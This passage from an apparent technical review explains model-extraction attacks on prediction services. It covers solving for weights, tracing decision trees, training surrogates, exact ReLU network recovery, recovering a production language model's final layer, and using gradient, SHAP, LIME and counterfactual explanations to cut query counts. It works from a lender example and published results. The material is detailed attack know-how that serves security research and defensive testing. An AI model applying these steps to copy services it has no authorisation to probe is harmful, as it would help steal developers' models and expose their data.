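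Tramèr and colleagues also copied models that they had trained on Amazon's service. By default, the service sorted each numeric input into bins that held equal shares of the training data. The researchers found the bin edges by looking for input values at which the confidence jumped. These edges are quantiles of the data, like LIME's default bin edges, so an attacker who copied the lender's model this way would also learn, without using explanations, how its customers' incomes are distributed.

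For a neural network, the equations can't be solved directly. The attacker adjusts the surrogate's weights until its confidences match the target's, but this search can end at the wrong weights. More queries make that less likely. Against a small network with 2,225 unknown weights and constants, 1,112 queries produced a copy that agreed with the target on 98.2 percent of test records and 94.3 percent of random inputs. With 11,125 queries, agreement was above 99.9 percent on both.

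Rounding the confidences makes the equations less accurate. If the lender rounded to one decimal place, the three queries would return 0.3, 0.7 and 0.1, and the attacker would calculate $s = 1.69a - 1.35b - 0.85$. For an applicant with both inputs at 1, this predicts a confidence of 0.38 instead of 0.5. With two decimal places, the attacker would get $1.99a - 1.00b - 0.99$, which is almost right. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments on models with several classes, rounding to four or five places had no effect. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still did far better than an attack that used only labels.

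An attacker can find the boundary between approval and refusal even when the service returns only labels, not log-odds. For an applicant with no debt, the attacker repeatedly halves the range of incomes and finds that the decision changes at an income of 0.5. With a debt of 0.5, it changes at 0.75. Those two points determine the line $b = 2a - 1$, which separates all approvals from all refusals. Ten halvings locate each point to within a thousandth, so the attack takes about 20 queries. It cannot recover the confidences, because log-odds of $4a - 2b - 2$ would give the same decisions.

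Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek published this type of attack in 2005. In tests by Tramèr and colleagues, it needed about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations built from the model's confidence scores. In a less exact method, the attacker trains a surrogate, queries the target on the inputs about which the surrogate is least certain, and retrains the surrogate on the results. After 827 queries on average, the surrogate agreed with the target on more than 99 percent of inputs.

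### Following the branches of a decision tree

A decision tree has no weights to solve for, but Tramèr and colleagues noticed that BigML, a prediction service, returned confidences that often differed between a tree's endpoints. An attacker could therefore use the confidence to recognize which endpoint an applicant had reached.

Suppose the lender's tree has three endpoints:

| Income | Debt | Response |
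|---|---|---|
| 40 or less | Any | Refused, confidence 0.91 |
| Above 40 | 30 or less | Approved, confidence 0.87 |
| Above 40 | Above 30 | Refused, confidence 0.64 |

The attacker starts with an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 20, and sees a confidence of 0.87. With the debt unchanged, an income of 0 gives 0.91 and an income of 100 gives 0.87. The endpoint must therefore change at some income between 0 and 60, and repeatedly halving that range puts the change at 40. The same search on debt finds a change at 30. The attacker now knows the full conditions for approval and has an example applicant at each of the other endpoints. Repeating the search from those applicants completes the tree.

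The search can miss a branch if two endpoints give identical responses. If both refusals had a confidence of 0.64, an attacker who kept debt at 50 and varied income would see no change at 40. Attackers could avoid this problem on BigML, which accepted queries with missing inputs. When a query reached a branching point that tested a missing input, the service returned the response for that point. Tramèr and colleagues could therefore explore a tree from the top down, one question at a time.

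| Tree | Endpoints | Distinct responses | Complete queries only | With missing inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 26 | 25 | 100% after 1,722 queries | 100% after 1,150 |
| Steak survey | 193 | 28 | 92.5% after 3,652 | 100% after 4,013 |
| Email spam | 219 | 78 | 87.2% after 42,324 | 99.7% after 21,808 |
| Tax patterns | 318 | 318 | 100% after 101,057 | 100% after 29,609 |

The percentages show how often the copy agreed with the target on test records. For the spam tree, complete queries alone gave a copy that agreed with the target on 100 percent of random inputs but only 87.2 percent of real emails. The branches it missed covered almost none of the possible inputs but a good share of real email, so testing on random inputs alone would not have revealed the errors.

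Rounding confidences protects trees more than logistic regressions, because more of their endpoints then have the same confidence. Rounding to three or four decimal places severely weakened the attack on most of the classification trees. But a tree that predicts a number, such as a loan amount, remains vulnerable, because the prediction itself usually identifies the endpoint.

### Training a surrogate

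An attacker targeting a large neural network usually has to settle for training a surrogate on the target's predictions. The attacker needs suitable inputs but doesn't have to know the target's structure.

An attacker can draw queries from public data. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) queried image classifiers with photographs unrelated to the classifiers' training data, then trained surrogates on the predictions. The surrogates performed well even when their design differed from the target's. The researchers also made a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for as little as $30. In some settings, learning which photographs to send reduced the number of queries needed.

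Tramèr and colleagues found that querying the inputs the surrogate was least certain about worked well for linear models but was little better than querying random inputs for neural networks. With labels only, they needed an average of 108,200 queries per network to reach 99.2 percent agreement on test records.

An attacker with no suitable data can generate the queries. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, treats this data-free extraction as a separate category. In *Data-Free Model Extraction*, Truong and colleagues (2021) trained a second network to produce images on which the surrogate and the target disagreed. They alternated this with training the surrogate on the target's outputs for those images. To improve the image generator, the attacker must know how the target's output changes with small changes in an image. The researchers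 estimated this by querying slightly altered copies, but gradient explanations can remove the need for these extra queries.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their surrogate reached 92 percent of the target's accuracy after 20 million queries. On photographs of house numbers, it reached 99 percent after 2 million. According to Oksuz and colleagues, a reproduction of the CIFAR-10 attack reached an accuracy of about 81 percent with 20 million queries, compared with roughly 88 percent in the original.

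We can infer little about the lender from these counts. Random pixels rarely resemble a photograph, but almost any combination of income, debt and years in a job describes a possible applicant. Twenty values for each of these three inputs make only 8,000 combinations. An attacker without customer records could submit every combination and train a surrogate on the answers.

### Copying accuracy or copying behavior

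A surrogate's accuracy can differ widely from its fidelity to the target. Two models that each classify 90 percent of applicants correctly could still disagree on 20 percent of them. A surrogate can also agree with the target merely because both are good at the same task.

An experiment by Jagielski and colleagues shows how large that second effect can be. Their target was an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram photographs. The attacker queried it with about 130,000 images from ImageNet, a public collection, and also used the remaining ImageNet images without labels. The surrogate's fidelity was 88.2 percent, measured on each model's top five guesses. But the same network trained on ImageNet's own labels, without querying the target, had a fidelity of 86.3 percent. The target's answers raised fidelity by about 2 percentage points and accuracy by about 1.

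A lender testing its model against extraction attacks should also train a surrogate on public repayment data alone. If this surrogate already agrees with the lender's model on 85 percent of applicants, an attack that reaches 88 percent has gained only 3 percentage points from the model's predictions.

Unlabeled data can greatly reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. Jagielski and colleagues tested MixMatch, which also trains the surrogate on its own predicted labels for inputs the attacker never sent to the target. On CIFAR-10, 250 queries gave 88.8 percent fidelity with MixMatch and 53.6 percent without it. Without MixMatch, even 4,000 queries gave only 87.4 percent. However, the attacker in this test had all of the target's training images and lacked only their labels, and a rival lender would rarely have equivalent data.

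More queries do not remove the last differences between the surrogate's predictions and the target's. Fidelity stopped at about 93 percent, and rose only to 93.7 percent when Jagielski and colleagues gave the surrogate the target's random settings as well as its training data. The remaining differences came from the graphics processors, which do not carry out arithmetic identically every time. On images altered to fool the target, fidelity was between 65 and 74 percent. An attacker who needs a nearly perfect copy has to recover the weights.

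### Recovering a ReLU network exactly

Many neural networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and zero otherwise. A graph of the network's output therefore consists of flat pieces that meet at bends, and each bend is where a neuron switches on or off.

Suppose the lender's network has a single ReLU:

$$\text{score} = 5 + 3\max(0,\ 2a - b - 1)$$

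With no debt, the score stays at 5 until income reaches 0.5, then rises by 6 per unit of income. To find the bend, the attacker measures the slope at incomes of 0 and 1, extends the two straight lines and calculates that they cross at an income of 0.5 and a score of 5. One more query at that income confirms the score. If there were several bends in the range, the score there would normally differ from the calculated one, and the attacker would split the range and try again.

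At the bend, the attacker measures how much the slope changes in different directions:

| Direction | Change in slope |
|---|---|
| Income only | 3 × \|2\| = 6 |
| Debt only | 3 × \|−1\| = 3 |
| Both together | 3 × \|2 − 1\| = 3 |

Income's weight is therefore twice the size of debt's. If the weights had the same sign, the change for both together would be 9, so the signs must be opposite. If the weights are 2 and −1, the constant must be −1, because the neuron's sum is zero at the bend, where income is 0.5 and debt is 0. The attacker cannot separate these numbers from the multiplier of 3, but doesn't need to, because doubling the weights and constant while halving the multiplier would leave every score unchanged.

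The measurements at the bend fit a neuron with weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1, but also one with all three signs reversed. In this network, the score is flat where the neuron is off, so the flat side shows which signs are correct. In a larger network, other neurons add slopes on both sides, so flatness no longer identifies the signs. Jagielski and colleagues determined the signs for networks with one hidden layer (a layer between the inputs and the output) by finding an input at which every neuron's weighted sum, before its constant, is zero. They then moved one neuron's sum up and down and checked which change affected the output. This method requires the network to have more input values than hidden neurons.

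Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its output for any applicant and treat that as the input to the second layer. Repeating the procedure recovers the network layer by layer, but each layer is harder than the last. The attacker can't choose a deep layer's inputs directly, and has to work out which layer caused each bend. Small errors in early weights also carry over into later ones. *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* (2026) explains that an earlier neuron that is off near a bend contributes nothing there, so the attacker can't use that bend to learn the weight attached to that neuron. The attacker must combine several bends from the same neuron, found while different earlier neurons were on.

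### From one hidden layer to eight

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) extended exact recovery beyond a single hidden layer. The attack borrows ideas from code-breaking, since ciphers, like neural networks, alternate linear and nonlinear steps. But the time needed to find the neurons' signs grew exponentially with the number of neurons, which limited the attack to about three layers. In 2024, Canales-Martínez and colleagues showed how to find the signs in polynomial time, which grows much more slowly with network size. They applied their method to a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, or about 1.2 million parameters. The experiment assumed the attacker already knew the size of every weight.

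Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, carried out the whole attack on very narrow networks, with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each. They showed that earlier methods failed in deep networks because they treated bends caused by later layers as bends in the layer under attack, or tried to calculate weights from too little information. With 16 neurons per layer, the attack stopped at the seventh layer.

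All these attacks assume that the service returns raw outputs with 64-bit precision. If it returns only labels, the attacker has to study the boundary between two labels, which also bends where a neuron switches. Chen and colleagues (2024) developed an attack for this setting that takes exponential time, and Carlini and colleagues (2025) developed one that takes polynomial time. But their experiments on trained networks used information from inside the network for part of the attack.

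In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) identified a further obstacle. A neuron that is on for every input queried causes no visible bend, yet its weights affect all later layers. In deep networks, finding an input that switches such a neuron off can take exponentially many queries. They instead recovered the neuron's effect from bends caused by the next layer.

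A year later, the same team reported the first complete label-only attack on trained deep networks. Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, determined most signs without further queries, using about 50 bends per neuron that they had already collected. Their method compares the boundary's direction on the two sides of each bend, because the neuron's weights influence that direction only on the side where the neuron is on. *Normal Alignment* (2026) also uses the boundary's directions to improve sign recovery.

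The next table compares complete attacks on trained networks.

| Attack | Service returns | Hidden layers | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Raw outputs | 1 (100,000 parameters) | 1.2 million | 99.98% agreement on test images |
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | Raw outputs | 1 (100,000 parameters) | 3 million | Outputs nearly identical |
| Liu and colleagues, digits | Raw outputs | 8 of 8 neurons | 296 million | No relevant weight missing for 75% of inputs |
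| Liu and colleagues, photographs | Raw outputs | 8 of 8 neurons | 933 million | No relevant weight missing for 73% of inputs |
| Ito and colleagues, digits | Labels | 4 of 16 neurons | 5.3 billion | 98.5% agreement on random inputs |
| Ito and colleagues, digits | Labels | 6 of 16 neurons | 106 billion | 99.9% agreement on random inputs |

In 2016, Google charged at least 50 cents per 1,000 queries. At that price, the label-only attacks would have cost about $2.7 million and $53 million. At 1,000 queries per second, the larger attack would take more than three years. The attacks are still possible, but these networks are tiny by current standards, and training one this small would cost far less.

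The share of weights recovered is a poor measure of success. On photographs, Liu and colleagues recovered 99.9 percent of the weights that can affect the output, yet the network uses at least one of the missed weights on about 27 percent of inputs. One missed weight mattered for 23 percent of inputs. The choice of test inputs also matters. Ito and colleagues measured agreement on random noise, not pictures of digits, so their rates do not show how often the copy would agree with the original on the images the network was built to classify.

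Extraction attacks do not yet work on larger, more realistic networks. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) notes that the polynomial-time attacks do not apply to the larger image networks it studies, which use 16-bit arithmetic. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker privileged access to gradients, hidden activity and the target's own parameters, but on its largest artificial ReLU network the attack still recovered no neurons in the deepest hidden layer. The attack recovered 51 to 57 when the neurons passed on a small fraction of negative sums instead of zero.

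### The final layer of a language model

Attackers can recover one part of a much larger model exactly. A language model summarizes the text so far in an internal list of numbers, whose length is the model's hidden size. Its final layer multiplies this list by a matrix to produce a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. There are many more tokens than numbers in the list, so the scores cannot vary independently.

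Consider a model with a hidden size of 2 and four tokens. If the internal numbers are $u$ and $v$, the final layer might produce the scores $(u,\ v,\ u+v,\ u-v)$. Two prompts return

$$(1,\ 0,\ 1,\ 1) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (0,\ 1,\ 1,\ -1)$$

A third prompt returns $(2, 3, 5, -1)$, which is twice the first list plus three times the second. Every further answer will also be a combination of those two lists. The attacker can infer that the hidden size is 2, and the two lists describe the final layer up to an unknown mixing of $u$ and $v$. For a real model, the attacker collects more answers than the hidden size and counts how many are linearly independent.

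Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this method on commercial services in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. The services did not return every score, but some returned probabilities for the most likely tokens and let callers raise the score of any token. By raising the scores of different tokens in turn, the researchers could work out the complete list. For less than $20, they recovered the final layers of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the hidden size of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000.

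OpenAI and Google changed their services in response to make the attack harder. One defense the researchers proposed was to stop callers from both raising a token's score and seeing probabilities in the same request. The attack reveals facts about a model's design that its developer may want to keep secret, but it does not produce a working copy, because the earlier layers stay hidden. Someone who wants a working copy would train another model on the target's written answers, a form of distillation.

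### Which attack to use as the baseline

To measure how much extra information explanations leak, a tester needs to compare against the strongest prediction-only attack that can be run on the service. The table lists what each method requires and how to recognize a failed attempt.

| Method | Requirements | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Equation solving | Scores or confidences with enough decimal places, a known type of model, and at least as many independent equations as unknowns | The recovered formula gives the wrong confidence for new applicants |
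| Tree path-finding | Free choice of inputs, and responses that differ between endpoints | Applicants who meet the same recovered conditions get different responses |
| Surrogate training | Realistic inputs, or enough queries to generate them | Fidelity is no higher than that of a model trained without the target, or is low near the cutoff |
| Exact ReLU recovery | A known network design, free choice of inputs, and very precise outputs or billions of labels | Predicted bends do not appear, or many inputs depend on missing weights |
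| Final-layer recovery | Token scores, or a way to reconstruct them | The number of independent answers keeps rising with every new prompt |

The tester can detect most of these failures by saving some queries to test the finished copy. For the lender, these queries should include real applicants and applicants near the cutoff, because random inputs can mislead, as they did with the spam tree.

The baseline also limits how many queries an explanation can save. If the lender returns scores from its three-input weighted sum, an explanation can save at most three queries. If the lender returns only labels from a neural network, the attacker may need many thousands of queries to build a good surrogate, so an explanation could save far more.

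## Extracting a model from gradients and feature attributions

An attacker can use feature attributions to read the model's parameters directly, to provide extra training data for a surrogate model, or to help choose which input to query next. How many queries this saves depends on the type of model, the number of input features, and how closely the attributions follow the model's gradient.

### Reading the weights from gradients

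The gradient of the lender's weighted sum consists of its weights, but the gradient of a logistic regression's confidence $p$ is the weights multiplied by $p(1-p)$, so recovering them takes one extra step. The two-input model from the previous section has log-odds of $2a - b - 1$ for income $a$ and debt $b$. An applicant with an income of 1 and no debt gets a confidence of 0.731 and a gradient of 0.393 for income and −0.197 for debt. Dividing both by 0.731 × 0.269 gives weights of 2 and −1. A confidence of 0.731 means log-odds of 1, so the constant is 1 − 2 = −1, and the attacker has needed one request instead of three. If the service returned a label instead of a confidence, the same gradient would reveal only the ratio between the weights.

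Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, extended this idea to neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. Such a network computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{h} w_i \max(A_i \cdot x,\ 0)$$

where $h$ is the number of hidden neurons, $A_i$ holds the input weights of neuron $i$, and $w_i$ is its multiplier. The gradient is the sum of $w_iA_i$ over the neurons that are on, so it stays the same until a neuron switches on or off.

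Suppose the lender's network is

$$\text{score} = 3\max(0,\ 2a-b) + 4\max(0,\ b-a)$$

The attacker keeps income at 0.4 and varies debt.

| Debt | Neurons that are on | Gradient (income, debt) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | First | (6, −3) |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | Both | (2, 1) |
| Above 0.8 | Second | (−4, 4) |

The attacker sees only the gradients and repeatedly halves the range to find the points where they change. At a debt of 0.4, the gradient changes by (−4, 4), which is the second neuron's weights times its multiplier. At 0.8, it changes by (−6, 3). That change could come from a neuron with those weights switching on, or from one with weights of (6, −3) switching off. The first gradient in the table is exactly (6, −3), so the neuron was on from the start and switches off at 0.8. For larger networks, Milli and colleagues determine the signs by solving linear equations built from $2h$ of the network's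 outputs.

With more neurons, the switching points lie closer together and each search has to be finer. Milli and colleagues prove that the attack needs on the order of $h \log h$ queries for a network with $h$ neurons. An attacker who receives only outputs needs at least on the order of $dh$ queries, where $d$ is the number of inputs, because the network has $dh + h$ unknown numbers and each output supplies one equation. A gradient supplies $d$ numbers, so it reduces the number of queries by roughly a factor of $d$. That factor is several hundred for a small image, but only about three for a lender's model with three inputs.

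The proof also makes assumptions that a lender's network might not meet. The hidden neurons' weight lists must be linearly independent, so there can't be more hidden neurons than inputs. The neurons must have no constant terms, and the service must return exact gradients of the raw output.

### Training a surrogate to match gradients

For deeper networks, Milli and colleagues trained a surrogate $\hat f$ to match the target's gradients as well as its predictions, minimizing

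$$\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla \hat f(x)\|^2 + \lambda\,\ell(x)$$

where $\ell(x)$ measures the difference between the two predictions and $\lambda$ sets its importance. The attacker's images came from the same collections as the target's: MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10.

| Target network | Images | Approximate reduction in queries |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | MNIST | 1,000 times |
| Two layers | MNIST | 100 times |
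| Convolutional | MNIST | 100 times |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 100 times |
| VGG11 and ResNet-18, two deeper networks | CIFAR-10 | 10 times |

On MNIST, the copy of the convolutional network reached 95 percent accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries for predictions alone. Much of that saving comes from the size of the responses. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so ten gradients contain at least 7,840 numbers, while 1,000 predictions with ten class confidences each contain 10,000. A limit on the number of requests would therefore do less to protect a service that returns gradients. (These figures are for accuracy on the true labels, so they do not show how often the copy agreed with the target.)

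The gains shrank when the attacker chose the wrong type of surrogate. Gradients reduced the number of queries by a factor of about 100 when a two-layer network copied a one-layer network, but at first by a factor of only about 10 when a one-layer network copied a two-layer one. They helped very little when ResNet-18 copied VGG11. Gradients helped more when the attacker had no suitable images and queried random noise. On MNIST, the copy of the convolutional network reached 84 percent accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 71 percent after 10,000 prediction-only queries.

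### Gradients in data-free attacks

In the data-free attack by Truong and colleagues, the image generator learns from how the disagreement $L$ between the surrogate and the target changes with each pixel. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x L = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat y}\,\nabla \hat f(x) + \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial y}\,\nabla f(x)$$

where $\ell$ measures the gap between the surrogate's output $\hat y$ and the target's output $y$. The attacker can calculate everything here except $\nabla f(x)$, the target's gradient. A gradient explanation supplies this missing term without extra queries.

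For example, suppose the lender's model gives an invented applicant a score of 39 and the surrogate gives 45. Another $1,000 of income would add 0.8 to the lender's score and 0.5 to the surrogate's, narrowing the gap from 6 to 5.7. To widen the gap, the attacker should therefore try a lower income. Without the explanation, the attacker would need another query to find the 0.8.

*MEGEX* (Miura, Hasegawa and Shibahara, 2021) put this into practice. According to the 2026 review by Oksuz and colleagues, its surrogate reached 81 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 2.5 million queries, while Miura and colleagues' reproduction of the attack by Truong and colleagues needed 20 million to match that. After 20 million queries, MEGEX reached about 92 percent. The eightfold saving probably overstates how much the explanations help, because the reproduction was less accurate than the original attack.

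Services often process gradients to make them easier to read. Miura, Shibahara and Yanai (2022) tested how this affects extraction in a follow-up study, also titled *MEGEX*. On CIFAR-10, surrogates trained with SmoothGrad reached about 60 percent accuracy when the explanation averaged over 25 noisy copies of the image, and about 40 percent when it used one or ten. An attacker would have done better to ignore these explanations and estimate the gradient from predictions. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs, SmoothGrad worked about as well as raw gradients. On photographs of house numbers, every method gave similar results, even with an untrained generator, so the gradient added little. The researchers conclude that harder tasks require more exact gradients.

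The follow-up also attacked Integrated Gradients, with poor results on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. The attacker requests a second explanation with every input value slightly increased and recovers the gradient from the difference between the two explanations. With a baseline of zero, an income of 45 in the lender's weighted sum has an attribution of 0.8 × 45 = 36. If all the inputs rise by 1 percent, the attribution becomes 36.36. Dividing the difference, 0.36, by 0.01 and then by 45 gives the weight, 0.8.

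The published formula leaves out that last division by the input value. The experiment also enlarged the inputs by only one part in 100 million, a change that standard 32-bit arithmetic would round away. Miura and colleagues instead attribute the poor results to the fact that deep networks are approximately linear only over very small distances. Any of these problems could have made the attack fail, so its failure is only weak evidence that Integrated Gradients protect a model.

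### Matching other explanations

A surrogate can learn from explanations other than gradients. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) describes the general approach of training the surrogate to reduce both its prediction errors and the distance between its explanations and the target's.

Feature attributions can help an attacker distinguish between surrogate models that give the same answer for different reasons. Suppose a lender's model approves an applicant with a high income and little debt. One surrogate might approve the applicant because of the income and another because of the low debt. Both predict the label correctly, but an attribution that assigns nearly all the weight to income favors the first surrogate.

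Yan and colleagues developed several attacks of this kind on image classifiers. One of them, DTMEA, trains a surrogate to reproduce the target's answers and explanations at the same time. Adding explanations raised the surrogate's accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on MNIST and 1.53 on Fashion-MNIST, but by up to 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100, its 100-class version. According to the 2026 review, this is a relatively clean comparison because the surrogate's design was the same with and without explanations.

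XaMEA, another of their attacks, also combines predictions with explanations, and its largest gains were again on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Part of the advantage remained when the attackers derived the explanations themselves, so that part is not marginal leakage. *Explanation-based data-free model extraction attacks* (2023) introduced DMEAE, which needs no collected images. It outperformed two earlier data-free attacks on CIFAR-10 and images of house numbers, but comparing complete attacks does not isolate the effect of the explanations.

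### Copying graph networks

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic*, applied explanation matching to graph neural networks, which process data made of connected points. The target models predicted properties of molecules, with atoms as the points and bonds as the connections. The explanations gave each atom an importance score.

Their attack, EGSteal, matches the order of the atoms instead of their scores, because different explanation methods use different scales. For each pair in which the target ranks atom $i$ above atom $j$, the surrogate receives a penalty of

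$$-\log \sigma(\hat E_i - \hat E_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $\hat E_i$ is the surrogate's own importance score for atom $i$. If the surrogate scores $i$ one point higher than $j$, the penalty is 0.31. If it scores $i$ one point lower, the penalty is 1.31.

EGSteal also uses the explanations to create training examples without querying the target again. It removes some of the least important atoms, or changes their bonds, and assumes that the target's output would stay the same. Likewise, if time in the job had almost no influence on the lender's refusal, an attacker could vary it and label every variation "refused". Some of those labels would be wrong if a large enough change in time in the job altered the decision.

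The table shows fidelity in percent. The middle column gives the best result from three earlier graph-network attacks that do not use explanations.

| Dataset | Basic surrogate, predictions only | Best earlier graph attack | EGSteal |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 76.2 | 80.4 | 87.8 |
| NCI109 | 74.4 | 76.7 | 86.0 |
| AIDS | 87.7 | 88.3 | 93.3 |
| Mutagenicity | 80.7 | 85.1 | 88.8 |
| HIV | 95.0 | 97.6 | 95.5 |
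| Tox21 | 86.2 | 89.4 | 88.5 |
| BACE | 28.7 | 60.8 | 64.9 |

On NCI109, EGSteal beat the basic surrogate by 11.6 percentage points and the best earlier attack by 9.3. On HIV and Tox21, an earlier attack had higher fidelity, but fidelity is a poor guide there because both datasets have very uneven classes. The winning attack on HIV had a fidelity of 97.56 percent with no variation between runs, and a copy that gave every molecule the more common answer would produce that pattern. EGSteal was better than the earlier attacks at ranking molecules by their likelihood of being active.

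The gain on NCI109 also depended on the explanation method. It was 11.6 points with Graph-CAM, which calculates each atom's importance from the network's final layers, but only 4.1 with raw gradients. Ma and colleagues suggest that Graph-CAM did well because the surrogate produced its own explanations with the same method. The advantage over the basic surrogate shrank as the attacker's query budget grew.

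Removing the explanation matching weakened the attack more than removing the extra training examples did. But matching explanations was not enough by itself. An adaptation of Milli and colleagues' method reached only 75.7 percent on NCI109, barely above the basic surrogate.

### Choosing the next query

*AUTOLYCUS* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2023) uses explanations to decide which inputs to query, but trains its surrogate only on the target's labels. The attacker knows the type of model and the range of each input feature, and starts with one or more records for each label. The attack has six steps.

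1. Send a record to the service, which returns a label and a LIME or SHAP explanation.
2. If the attacker has not yet collected enough records with that label, save the record and its label. Otherwise, move on to the next record.
3. Select the $k$ inputs with the largest attributions.
4. Create new records by changing those inputs. With LIME, move each value just past an edge of its bin. With SHAP, which has no bins, add or subtract a step of a chosen size.
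5. Discard impossible values and duplicates, and put the remaining records at the end of the queue.
6. Repeat until the query budget or the queue runs out, then train several surrogates on the saved records and keep the one that best predicts labels left out of its training.

Suppose the attacker starts with the lender's refused applicant, who has an income of 45, a debt burden of 35 percent and two years in the job. LIME's nearest edges are an income of 52, a debt burden of 33 percent and two years in the job. With $k = 3$, the attacker creates three applicants, each with one changed value: an income of 52.01, a debt burden of 32.99 percent or 2.01 years in the job. They score 44.6, 40.2 and 39.0, so the lender refuses them all.

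In the next round, the attacker keeps the applicant's higher income and also lowers the debt burden to 32.99. The score is now 45.8, and the lender approves the loan. The attacker has found applicants on both sides of the cutoff, although none of LIME's edges lies on it. With SHAP, the attacker would have reached approval in one round with an income step of 10, or in eight rounds with a step of 1.

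Oksuz and colleagues tested the attack on six datasets: flowers, crops, breast cancer, census incomes, nursery school applications and mushrooms. The main targets were decision trees, logistic regressions, random forests, naive Bayes classifiers and nearest-neighbor classifiers. The next table compares some of the results with those of attacks that use predictions alone.

| Data and target | AUTOLYCUS | Earlier attack |
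|---|---|---|
| Flowers, logistic regression | 100% fidelity after 100 queries | 100% after 644 |
| Flowers, decision tree | 100% after 10 | 100% after 246 |
| Breast cancer, logistic regression | 99.2% after 100 | No query count reported |
| Census incomes, logistic regression | 99.8% after 1,000 | 100% after 1,485 |
| Census incomes, decision tree | 93.7% after 1,000 | 100% after 18,323 |

These savings are less certain than they look. The flower dataset has only 150 records, so perfect fidelity means agreement on about 22 test flowers. For the tree trained on census incomes, AUTOLYCUS used far fewer queries but produced a less faithful copy. The researchers claimed a 6.4-fold saving for breast cancer by using the query count of 644 from the flower data, but they say in their 2026 review that no ratio can be established. The breast cancer data have 30 inputs, so an attacker who received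 exact confidences could recover a plain logistic regression with 31 queries. AUTOLYCUS receives labels instead of confidences, so a fairer comparison would be with another attack that uses only labels.

The number of inputs that the attack changes also matters. With LIME and a logistic regression trained on the census data, fidelity never rose above 77 percent when the attacker changed only the top-ranked input, but reached 95 percent after 1,000 queries when the attacker changed the top five. On the nursery school data, fidelity averaged about 91 percent with LIME and 81 percent with SHAP, even though the attacker started with five records per label for SHAP and only one for LIME. LIME's advantage is consistent with its role in the search, where its edges supply values to try. Magara and colleagues later found that choosing inputs by rank had no systematic advantage over choosing them at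 random.

AUTOLYCUS fails on images when the explanation treats each pixel as a separate input. Individual pixels then have almost equal attributions, so their ranking is nearly arbitrary, and changing three of them rarely changes the model's prediction. An attacker would need explanations that group pixels into meaningful regions and a search that changes whole regions.

### How much of the gradient survives

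The MEGEX results suggest that the label "gradient-based" is a poor guide to an explanation's risk. The 2026 review concludes that the risk depends on how faithfully the explanation preserves the signal the attack needs. For attacks that solve for weights or train an image generator, that signal is the gradient.

SHAP values can preserve or hide the gradient. In a weighted sum, SHAP values for two applicants with different incomes reveal the income weight, as the earlier algebra showed. But suppose the lender adds two points for each year in the job up to 10 years, and nothing after that. The background customers average six years in the job, and none has more than 10. The table compares the SHAP value and the gradient for two applicants.

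| Years in the job | SHAP value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | +2 per year |
| 15 | +8 | 0 |

An attacker who treated SHAP values as gradients would be wrong about both applicants. SHAP gives time in the job a large value for the applicant with 15 years, although another year would change nothing, and a value of zero for the applicant with six years, although another year would add two points.

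Averaging can also hide the gradient, but only where the gradient changes over short distances. For the lender's weighted sum, SmoothGrad returns exactly the raw gradient, because the gradient is the same for every noisy copy of an applicant. In a deep image network, the copies can have very different gradients, but Milli and colleagues found almost no difference between SmoothGrad and raw gradients even on deep networks. Their surrogate also learned from predictions on real images, so it probably depended less on exact gradients than MEGEX's image generator did.

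Attacks that use explanations in other ways do not need the gradient. EGSteal gained more from Graph-CAM than from raw gradients, and AUTOLYCUS can copy a decision tree, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. If the lender used a decision tree, an attacker would learn almost nothing from a raw gradient but could still use LIME's edges to choose which applicants to invent next.

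## Extracting a model from counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual reveals a point at or near the decision boundary, which an attacker who sees only labels would have to search for. One such point can reveal the whole decision rule of a linear model. For more complicated models, an attacker usually needs many counterfactuals and uses them to train a surrogate.

### Recovering a linear model from one answer

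The lender's two-input logistic regression gives log-odds of $2a - b - 1$ for income $a$ and debt $b$, and the lender approves anyone whose log-odds are zero or more. Suppose the lender now measures both inputs relative to an average applicant, so they can be negative. The attacker submits an average applicant, (0, 0), whose log-odds are −1. The lender refuses the loan and returns the nearest applicant it would approve, (0.4, −0.2).

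The shortest path from a point to a straight line meets the line at a right angle, so the changes in income and debt are proportional to the model's weights. Income's weight is twice the size of debt's and has the opposite sign, so the boundary has the form $2a - b = c$. The counterfactual lies on the boundary, so $c$ = 0.8 + 0.2 = 1. Since the lender refused the applicant at (0, 0), it must approve applicants for whom $2a - b$ is at least 1.

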